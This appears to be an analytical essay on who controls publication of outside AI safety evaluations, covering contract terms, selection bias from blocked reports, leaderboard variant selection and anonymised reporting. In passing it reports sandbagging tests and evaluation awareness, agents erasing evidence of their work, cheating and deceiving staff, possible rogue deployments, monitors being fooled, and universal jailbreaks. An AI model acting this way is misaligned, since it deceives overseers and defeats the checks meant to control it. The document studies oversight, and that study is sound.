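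METR defends the arrangement as a way to try out third-party evaluation "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". That is reasonable for a pilot, because developers would probably share less if every disclosure risked publication, and METR would then have less information for its assessments. The arrangement becomes harder to defend when a developer cites the evaluation as independent confirmation that its model is safe, because readers then need to know that METR could also have published a worse conclusion.

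### What the companies say about their terms

For its safety index, the Future of Life Institute asks developers about their publication terms. The Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions give the broadest available comparison, though the later one includes only evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prior approval for pre-release results; no approval for independent tests of the released model; final say over system cards | The same terms; some findings stay internal |
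| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after review and possible redaction; Anthropic also writes its own summary | The same terms |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluators unnamed; Google DeepMind writes the reports internally | Evaluators named; Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries and has the final say |
| Meta | No information | Eight testers named; publication terms not specified |
| xAI | Evaluators unnamed; they may publish after review and possible redaction | No survey answers; no details in the system card |
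| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval | No outside pre-release testing commissioned |

Much of this is self-reported. The 2025 entries for xAI and Z.ai come from the companies' survey answers, and Google DeepMind's come from its survey answers and a technical report. The 2026 publication terms for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also come from the companies' answers. OpenAI's are the easiest to believe because they match its published contracts and METR's account as an evaluator. For the rest, readers mostly have to rely on the developer's description of a contract that the evaluator may not be free to discuss.

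Anthropic's answer is that an evaluator may publish after "company review/possible redaction", which leaves open who decides when they disagree about a redaction. If Anthropic decides, it has a right of approval over at least parts of the text. Its redactions can be extensive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote "We redacted a lot" when METR published a report on the speed of Anthropic's AI development in November 2026. He also wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions.

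Google DeepMind's practice changed the most. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers chose their own methods, then gave the company their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google DeepMind's experts rated how serious the model's outputs were and wrote the reports, and the company did not name the testers individually. An unnamed evaluator cannot easily object to a misleading summary, since it would first have to reveal that it did the work. Readers also cannot look up its expertise or ask it what it found. By 2026 Google DeepMind was naming Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the only publication arrangement it described was still its own summary. The company may allow evaluators to publish their findings, but it gives no sign that it does.

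The public can learn more from several reports that needed a developer's approval than from a freedom to publish that nobody uses, so publication terms should be judged alongside the amount of testing a developer commissions. In 2025 Z.ai reported the most permissive terms of all. Its tester was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under a government ministry, which looked at what Z.ai called "general safety issues". In 2026 Z.ai reported no outside pre-release testing, so there was nothing to publish. OpenAI has much stricter terms but commissions many more tests, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment in 2026 partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers. The institute found no public mention of outside pre-release testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

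The survey also included a much stronger option, that the company had committed in advance to reproduce an independently written report in its model card (another name for a system card) without redactions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the question, and none of them chose this option. A developer that made this promise might have to publish a hazardous detail or a trade secret. It could reduce that risk by promising to print the evaluator's conclusions in full while keeping the right to remove specific details from the rest of the report.

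### When the developer summarises someone else's work

Many readers will learn about an outside evaluation only from the few sentences in the system card. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that it sometimes prints excerpts it has agreed on with the evaluator and sometimes writes its own summary. It shows evaluators any summary it plans to publish so that they can confirm it is factually accurate. They can ask for corrections, but OpenAI has the final say. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also write their own summaries, and neither mentioned a similar check in its survey answer.

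A check for factual accuracy may not reveal that a number has been left out. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, a behaviour called sandbagging. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. Apollo then read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples without the threat.

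A system card could truthfully report that GPT-5.5 did not underperform even when it had a reason to, and Apollo could confirm that the sentence was accurate. But if the card left out the figure for the model's awareness of being tested, readers would be too reassured, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) described both results and explained that the awareness figure was a reason for caution. Still, an evaluator's protection is weak if it can correct what the developer has written but cannot object to what the developer has left out.

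An evaluator could publish its own report so that readers can compare it with the developer's summary, but publishing before the model's release may require the developer's approval. The evaluator could instead ask for a narrower right in the contract, such as having its name removed from the summary or adding a sentence saying that it disagrees. Neither would reveal confidential information.

Evaluators have reason to care about how developers use their names. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said that outside evaluators including METR and Frontier Design had tested the model. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reported this immediately before Anthropic's claim that the model was much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse. A hurried reader could easily think that METR had confirmed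 the claim. Readers could at least check METR's own report on the model, dated 22 September.

Some outside experts never write a report. OpenAI had a panel of specialists try their own biology scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, score how much the models would help a novice, and give their views in surveys. OpenAI then described the exercise in the system cards. Each specialist can say whether the summary matches their own experience, but probably not whether it matches the panel's answers as a whole.

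OpenAI handled a review of its open-weight model gpt-oss better. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outside reviewers to criticise the method, and published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI still wrote the account, but readers could see that the reviewers had disagreed with it on some points. Other developers could do the same without giving evaluators any new power over the system card.

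### Two developers testing each other

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and each published its own findings, so neither had to rely on the other to summarize its work. Each also had good reason to accept some unwelcome results, because if it tried to suppress the other's findings, it could expect the same in return. A nonprofit evaluator has no comparable leverage over a developer.

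But this was an easy case for consent because the models were already public, so each company had less to lose than with an unreleased one. The terms OpenAI later published also do not require its approval for results from a generally available model. Two competitors could find it much harder to agree about an unreleased model, since each would learn what the other was about to sell. They might also avoid raising problems they share, which an outside evaluator would have less reason to do.

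### What the industry recommends

Developers and their industry body have given evaluators much advice about what to report but very little about who decides. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that good assessors document their methods clearly, report their results comprehensively and are open about uncertainty. It also says that developers should give assessors only the information necessary, and that assessors should maintain confidentiality agreements. It does not say whether the results should go to the public or only to the developer. The Forum lists "protocols for sharing findings" among matters that still need work.

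The Forum usefully distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirming a developer's own tests, examining the model with independent methods, and adding expertise that the developer's staff lack. The public has only a modest claim to see the notes of a virologist hired to help design an internal test. It has a much stronger claim to see what outsiders concluded if the company tells the public that they confirmed its safety claims. A contract could reasonably give the developer more control over publication in the first case than in the second, though the Forum does not draw this conclusion itself.

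OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is more detailed. It recommends that an evaluation report state what claim the test supports, what the tasks were like, which system the evaluator tested and how much compute it allowed. The report should also explain how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities and checked for problems such as cheating. The playbook's examples show why these details matter. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. In a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. The model was still improving at the higher limit, so its score was only a lower bound on what it could do.

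OpenAI makes all of these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Some exception is necessary, but most of the listed details, such as the token limit or the number of successes that came from cheating, are of very little use to attackers and competitors. The playbook does not say who decides whether a concern justifies an omission. For an unreleased model, OpenAI's contracts leave that decision to OpenAI.

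## How a right to block publication distorts the public record

A developer can mislead the public without altering any report by refusing consent more often when the findings are bad. Suppose outside teams evaluate 100 models and find a serious problem in 30 of them. Developers consent to the publication of 15 of the 30 bad reports and 65 of the 70 clean ones. Of the 80 published reports, 15 (19%) describe a serious problem, although the true rate is 30%. Of the 20 unpublished reports, 15 (75%) describe one.

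All 80 published reports may be accurate and complete, so nobody would find the error by checking them one at a time. Secrecy alone does not cause it either. If developers had blocked a fifth of the bad reports and a fifth of the clean ones, readers would have seen 24 bad reports out of 80, which is exactly 30%. With $p$ for the true share of models with a problem, and $b$ and $c$ for the shares of bad and clean reports that developers let through, the share that readers see is

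$$\frac{pb}{pb + (1-p)c}$$

This equals $p$ only when $b = c$. Readers could correct the published figure if they knew $b$ and $c$, but they would have to get those rates from the people who hold the blocked reports.

Readers usually can't tell a model whose report was blocked from one that was never evaluated, so they can't single out the 20 models with blocked reports for suspicion. If there are also 100 unevaluated models with the same 30% rate of serious problems, then 120 models have no public report, and 45 of them (37.5%) have a serious problem. Someone who finds no report on a model should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it has a serious problem only from 30% to 37.5%.

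### Why silence might count as bad news

Some economists would expect this problem to resolve without a law, because developers would disclose voluntarily through a process called unraveling. Suppose five developers each know their own model's safety score, from 1 to 5, and everyone knows that they know. If all five say nothing, outsiders assume the average, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 2, so the developer with 3 publishes too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, and outsiders can infer its score.

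Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal each one but cannot lie, and the buyer decides how much to buy. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he will only choose a report that leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so since they are never too low, they cannot be too high either. They must therefore match the full data in every case, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

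The argument is somewhat convincing in the first half of the example, where everyone knows that outsiders tested all 100 models. Readers would think a model with no published report was 75% likely to have a serious problem. The five developers that blocked clean reports would publish them to escape that suspicion. Readers could then conclude that every model still without a published report had a serious problem. If some problems were milder than others, the developers with the mildest would publish next.

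### What fails when the test is secret

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) reduce the argument to two conditions: the market knows that the firm always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) lists more, including that quality has a single dimension, that buyers will pay for any improvement, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from a firm's silence.

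If the test is secret, the first condition fails, because readers cannot tell a developer with a bad report from one with no report. Milgrom explicitly lets his buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but no reader of a system card can verify that. Secrecy also undermines another of Dranove and Jin's conditions, that buyers know how quality varies across the market. Readers in the example would probably think the rate of serious problems is 19%, the rate in the published reports.

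Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024) credits the economist Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 what happens next: sellers with bad results hide among those with none. Suppose every developer in the example publishes a clean report and blocks a bad one. Silence then covers 130 models, 60 of them bad, so readers think a silent model 46% likely to have a problem. A developer with a bad report prefers that to certainty, and the unraveling stops. If $q$ is the share of models that outsiders test, the probability that a silent model is bad is

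$$\frac{p}{1 - q(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 30%, this is 32% if outsiders test a tenth of all models, 46% if they test half and 81% if they test nine tenths. The lack of a published result becomes stronger evidence against a model as testing becomes more common, even if the terms of publication stay the same.

Even when a test is not secret, a missing report does not always mean a bad result. A report may contain hazardous details or trade secrets, and readers can't tell a developer with an innocent reason for silence from one with a guilty reason. A developer with good results may also have little reason to publish them if customers won't pay more for a safer model or don't notice that a report is missing. Strong performers in other fields have stayed silent too. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites studies in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the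 highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a system card has room for five outside tests, its readers should assume that any others went no better than the worst of the five, but they need to know that there were others.

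### When the evaluator decides how much to reveal

So far we have assumed that the evaluator only passes on what it finds. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) examines a certifier that chooses how much to tell buyers. It finds that a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

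A certifier can earn more by disclosing less. Suppose 100 sellers have goods with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows what its own goods are worth. The certifier offers a certificate that proves only that the seller bought one. If buyers assume that uncertified goods are worthless, every seller needs the certificate. Certified goods then sell for the average value, 50, so the certifier can charge each seller nearly 50 and earn almost 5,000. If the certificate stated the exact value, sellers of poor goods would not pay that much. The best single fee would be 25, only the better half would pay it, and the certifier would earn 1,250. If some goods were harmful, the certifier would need a minimal standard to keep them out, but it would have no reason to disclose more.

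This result depends on who pays and on whether the seller can change its quality. It assumes that the seller pays the fee, has no other certifier to turn to and already knows its quality, which is fixed in advance. It also assumes that the certifier learns the true quality and can commit to a rule about what it reveals, as Quesada and Peyrache's *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* explains. When sellers can choose how good to make their product, buyers need real information to reward the effort. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that the certifier's best policy can then range from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. Developers can make their models safer, so Albano and Lizzeri's paper is probably the better guide to AI.

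Lizzeri's model does not fit METR well, since METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It would fit a paid auditor whose clients mainly want a badge much better. Pass/fail certifiers in other industries already behave similarly. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* (2018) that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically treat exact test results as confidential.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. Dranove and Jin are less optimistic, because sellers can shop around, especially if nobody can see where they applied. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any one evaluator has a 30% chance of missing. A developer that hires one evaluator gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it hires five who work independently, and publishes only the best report, that report is clean 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). The published record will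 therefore be too favourable even if every evaluator is honest and unbiased.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best measurements of this kind of selection in AI come from a ranking of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, which the organisation LMArena runs, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks them to vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each AI model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$ and beats model $j$ with probability

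$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests themselves in early 2025 to identify the anonymous models being tested privately. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the separate vision leaderboard. They found none from academic labs. Providers could see how their variants scored and publish only the one they preferred. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants made one public, in second place.

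The researchers could not see the scores of the variants that providers kept private, so they estimated the advantage in two other ways. The first was a simulation. If $N$ variants have scores scattered around the same average with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is about $1.5\sigma$ above that average for 10 variants and $1.9\sigma$ for 20. The simulated gain therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$, and it does not measure what Meta or Google gained. The paper also reports this gain inconsistently. A summary box gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

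In the other, a live experiment, the team entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team disclosed in the paper that most of the lead authors worked at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

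LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its pre-release testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had tested for either xAI or OpenAI. LMArena also argued that the simulation's 100 points came from an arbitrary choice of variance. Its own analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

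The point about overlapping margins is correct but does not answer the criticism, because picking the best of several scores exploits this kind of random error. If the margins are 95% intervals, each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. The point about new votes is much stronger, because a lucky early score will fade if people keep voting on the same model. LMArena can also fairly defend testing variants to find the best one, provided that the public gets the version that earned the score. This did not happen with Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was a version customised for human preference.

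LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private tests, for example three at a time. The provisional label addresses lucky scores but leaves the discarded variants' scores unpublished. LMArena's policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

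Chatbot rankings differ from safety evaluations, and nobody has counted blocked safety reports in the same way. It is worrying, though, that an evaluator usually tests an unreleased model once, over a few weeks, with no new votes afterwards to correct a lucky result.

### Three remedies on the same numbers

Developers and evaluators could agree on publication before they know the results, announce every evaluation when it starts, or report every withdrawal. These remedies would affect the invented example differently.

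| Terms | Bad reports among those published | Bad models among the silent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can block; tests are secret | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 120 (37.5%) |
| Publication agreed before results | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Every test announced at its start | 15 of 80 (19%) | Tested: 15 of 20 (75%); untested: 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Withdrawals counted but not named | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 120 (37.5%) |

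To correct the published rate directly, the parties must agree before the results are known that the conclusion will be published and which details the developer may remove. A contract signed before the results is not enough if it lets the developer refuse publication later, as OpenAI's contracts do. A loose exception would bring the distortion back. If developers used a "security" exception to block 6 of the 30 bad reports, readers would see 24 bad reports out of 94, or 26%.

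Announcing each test leaves the published rate at 19% at first, but it lets readers tell the 20 models with blocked reports from the 100 untested ones. Readers then know when a developer is withholding a report, which secrecy had prevented, so developers with clean or mildly bad reports have a reason to publish. The announcement needs a deadline, or a developer can say indefinitely that the report is on its way. It should also state how many versions the team will test, or a developer could try 27 and report on one. If the model's existence is secret, the evaluator could lodge a dated notice with a trusted body, which would publish it when the model launches.

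Publishing only the number of withdrawn reports gives readers less information than announcing the tests, but it is still useful. If 20 of 100 reports are missing and 15 of the published ones are bad, readers can work out that the true rate of bad reports is between 15% (if all 20 were clean) and 35% (if all were bad). They cannot tell which models to worry about. Naming the withdrawn models would give readers the same information as announcing the tests, but the evaluator would need the right to do so in its original contract, because a developer that has just seen a bad report is unlikely to grant it.

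### Would stricter terms mean fewer evaluations?

A developer that cannot block publication of an unfavorable report may decide not to commission an evaluation. Dranove and Jin cite two theoretical papers, from 1985 and 1994, in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to gather less information. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish every study.

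How much this matters depends on which developers drop out. If they drop out at random, stricter terms reveal more problems as long as at least 51 of the 100 evaluations still take place, because 30% of 51 is just over the 15 bad reports that the public sees now. But if the 15 developers that would have blocked a bad report already suspect the problem and refuse the test, the public reads 85 reports, 15 of them bad (18%), and has no report on 115 models, 45 of them bad (39%). This record is almost exactly the same as under the right to block, but those 15 developers no longer receive a private report that might have led them to fix the problem.

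Some economists would respond by asking for less detail. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a regulator that wants the public to know as much as possible chooses a less precise certificate, because more sellers then buy one and disclose it. They note that the simple Energy Star label for efficient appliances covers 96% of the American dishwasher market, while only about half of American municipal bonds have credit ratings, which are much more detailed. An AI developer might similarly commit in advance to publishing a short conclusion but refuse to commit to a full report. However, the best certificate in their model reveals exact quality only above some cut-off and groups together everything below it. This does little harm with dishwashers, but it would hide how bad the worst AI models are, which is what the public most needs to know.

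None of this work measures how many AI developers would refuse stricter terms. An evaluator could discourage refusals by publishing a list of the developers that refused. Some would have innocent reasons, such as a tight release schedule, but readers could then distinguish the 15 developers that suspected a problem from the 100 that nobody had asked.

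## Anonymised and pooled reports compared with named ones

A developer that would refuse a named evaluation may accept one that leaves out its name. The evaluator can give each model a pseudonym, so that readers can follow "the Green model" from one test to the next without learning who made it. It can pool results from several developers and publish only an average, a range or the best score. It can also report a finding without saying which company it concerns, as in "one of the four companies kept no record of what its AI agents did overnight". The evaluator still knows the names and can tell each developer privately how its model did.

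### What anonymity buys

An evaluator that cannot demand access needs developers to volunteer it, which can leave even a government in a weak position. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how British officials asked AI companies in 2023 for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies considered this out of the question, and the officials dropped the request rather than antagonise them and risk the access they already had. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), told the magazine that the institute wanted to stay on good terms with the companies and had little choice while testing was voluntary. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had already criticised this dependence on companies' agreement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open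 San Francisco branch*.

When developers can refuse access, anonymity is one of the few things an evaluator can offer in return for it. Suppose one of four developers has badly broken safeguards. If that developer and one other refuse to take part in a named exercise, the evaluator examines two sound companies and reports no serious problem. If all four accept an anonymous exercise, the evaluator can report that one of the four has broken safeguards. The anonymous report is much more useful to a legislator deciding whether the industry needs regulation, though it offers very little to a customer choosing between the four companies.

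Anonymity may also make developers more open. A company that has caught its own AI agents deceiving staff has a reason not to tell an outsider who will publish the incident under the company's name. It has less to fear if readers will learn only that such incidents happen in the industry.

Developers also dislike being compared with rivals, sometimes with good reason. In the earlier example, two models solved 83 and 87 of 100 tasks, which isn't a reliable difference, but a newspaper could still rank one above the other. Leaving out the names prevents this. The evaluator could instead publish the ranges and decline to rank the models, but it can't control what others do with named scores.

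These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them. To do so, someone would have to offer similar developers named and anonymous versions of the same evaluation and compare how many refuse each.

### Five models named by colour

AISI (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) set out its publication policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It said it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. It planned to publish a selection of its findings, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

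AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The report covered five publicly available models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI asked them more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology. Human experts answering the same questions had up to an hour for each and could search the web. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The most capable ones also solved more than half of 83 hacking challenges for high-school students, but struggled with 12 challenges for university students.

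The agent tests included short tasks, which would take a software engineer less than an hour, and longer ones, which could take up to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks and none of the longer ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks. In the safeguard tests, AISI first asked harmful questions directly. Green answered up to 28% of the private questions, the highest rate of the four models in that test. AISI then used fairly basic attacks, and all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

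Because AISI used the same colour for each model throughout, readers could learn things that an average would have hidden. Green was the weakest of the three models in the agent tests and the most willing to answer harmful questions, so its lower ability did not come with better safeguards. But a school that wanted to avoid Green could not tell which model it was. AISI also reported no agent results for Red or Yellow and no safeguard results for Yellow.

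AISI withheld the private questions, the wording of its attacks and the names of the models. Withholding the first two fits its stated policy and the usual reasons for secrecy, which are contamination and hazard. It gave no reason for replacing the names with colours. It was more likely protecting its relations with the companies, which it was then asking for access to unreleased models, than their trade secrets. The models were already on the market, and a percentage score reveals nothing about how a company trained its model. AISI gave each developer detailed findings about its own model, so the companies could still fix the faults, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

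### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For the next year and a half, AISI shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published the full report in December 2025 because it believed the public needed evidence about the rapid progress in AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) added that the government hoped to build trust and counter hype and misinformation.

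AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. By mid-2025 the best models could complete over 40% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. AISI did not label models or companies, explaining that it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. It also withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Unlike in 2024, readers cannot follow a model from chart to chart by its colour, so they cannot combine the results for any single model.

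Many of the charts show only the best result so far at each date. This works well for dangerous capabilities. If one public model can help with a sophisticated cyberattack, an attacker will use that model, and the weaker models' scores hardly matter. For safeguards, the worst result matters most, because an attacker can look for the model with the weakest ones. Suppose three equally capable models resist expert attackers for 10 minutes, one hour and seven hours. The best result is seven hours and the average is nearly three, but an attacker who tries all three models needs only 10 minutes.

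AISI reported that safeguards varied greatly between companies. In every system it tested, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. Basic, widely available techniques worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI wrote that the difference usually depended on how much effort a company had put into its defences and which systems it had chosen to protect most strongly. The public might want to hold a company responsible for weak safeguards that result from its own choices.

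Anonymity also makes one of AISI's main results hard to interpret. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that the second took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse, over seven hours compared with 10 minutes. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented this as an improvement "between model generations". That description is fair if the same company made both systems. If different companies made them, much of the gap might exist because one company was more careful than the other, and a gap like that could appear between two models released on the same day. AISI did not say who made either system, so readers cannot tell how much of the 40-fold difference is progress.

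By 2026 AISI was also publishing some results under models' names, including AISI's evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and combining the results into public assessments of the industry. METR piloted this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, the pilot produced a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four.

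The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. METR also examined incidents the companies had reported privately. It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

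METR wrote that its broad analysis and deep access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. This is some evidence that pooling helps, because a company that fears comparison might not have shared as much. But METR credits the access rather than the pooling, and it cannot know whether the companies would have granted the same access for four named reports.

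A pooled report hides only the differences between companies. METR found that none of the four companies' most capable models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which makes their plans easier to monitor. Because this was true of every company, readers know it about Anthropic and Meta as surely as they would from separate reports. If it had been true of only three, the public would have needed the fourth company's name to know whose monitoring to worry about.

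METR also named companies in places. It reported that one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic and posing as a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. It added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because a current model has to reason in writing, METR said, it would find the same thing very hard. A reader who saw only the first part of this finding would think much worse of Anthropic.

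Mixing named and unnamed findings can mislead people too. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* gave two examples in its story about the pilot: an OpenAI agent inserted code to erase evidence of how it did a task, and an Anthropic agent cheated. It attributed no incident to Google or Meta. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic had the worst-behaved models, when those two companies may just have been more open about their incidents. Companies that expect such coverage have a reason to ask for anonymity even when they have nothing unusual to hide.

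A report that names the company is not necessarily more informative than an anonymised or pooled one. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions to METR's November 2026 report removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

### What an unnamed finding costs

The most obvious drawback of anonymising or pooling results is that nobody can hold the responsible company to account. When a report names companies, journalists know which ones to question. Guidelight AI Standards, which promotes safe practices in AI development, compared five leading developers' preparations for a model that tries to escape human control. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI did best and Anthropic and Meta worst. OpenAI responded that it had a procedure for restricting a model's access, pausing its work or shutting it down completely,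 and had already used that procedure. Google said the comparison did not reflect all of its safety measures, but did not say whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

The public learned something from each reply, including Meta's refusal. If Guidelight had written that "two of the five companies" did worst, none of the five would have had to answer. However, Guidelight used only public documents, so a company with an excellent secret plan would have scored badly. METR's pilot provided much better evidence about what companies actually do, but with fewer names attached to it.

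Unnamed findings are of little use to people choosing a product, and they spread suspicion to companies that have done nothing wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover any developer it thinks has more than a 20% chance of a serious unfixed weakness. It then reads that one of four developers has such a weakness. Knowing nothing else, it gives each a 25% chance and refuses all four, three of them unfairly. If its limit were 30%, it would cover all four, including the one with the weakness. With a named report, it would refuse that one and cover the other three under either limit.

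Spreading the blame also weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose the weakness would cost $15 million to fix, and news of it would cost $40 million in lost business. A company that expects to be named will fix the weakness because that is cheaper than losing the business. If the public blames four unnamed companies equally, the company with the weakness loses only $10 million, so leaving it unfixed is cheaper. The other three also lose $10 million each, for a problem they do not have and cannot fix. Some companies will fix the problem anyway because the private report alarms them or they fear a lawsuit, but the public report gives them much less reason to.

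### Working out the name

Anonymity often fails to protect companies. Suppose an evaluator reports that one of four companies stopped monitoring its AI agents for part of January. To a reader, each company initially has a 25% chance of being the one. The reader then finds that two of them published incident reports showing that their monitors ran throughout January. If the reader trusts those reports, the chance rises to 50% for each of the other two. One of those two never stopped monitoring, but suspicion of it has doubled because two of its rivals published more than it did.

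More generally, if a finding applies to $m$ of $n$ companies and readers can rule out $r$ of those that are blameless, the chance for each remaining company is

$$\frac{m}{n - r}$$

as long as readers have no other reason to suspect one more than another.

| Companies ruled out | "One of four companies" | "Two of four companies" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| One | 33% | 67% |
| Two | 50% | 100% |

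When a report withholds names, a finding about two of the four companies is easier to trace than a finding about one, because readers have to rule out only two companies instead of three. It may still look safer to publish, since the blame seems less personal.

In 2024, people began guessing almost immediately which five models AISI had labelled by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that they included OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. The dates support her doubt about GPT-4o, because AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) states that the institute tested publicly available models in April, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May.

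A determined outsider could have gone much further by running the same tests on the leading public models and looking for one whose scores resembled Green's. The 95 school and university hacking challenges came from public competitions, some of the harmful questions came from a public collection called HarmBench, and AISI had just released its testing software. The match would have been rough, because small differences in the model version or the tools can change a score. But Green's combination of a low agent score and high willingness to answer harmful questions was unusual, and each additional result under the same colour would have narrowed the search.

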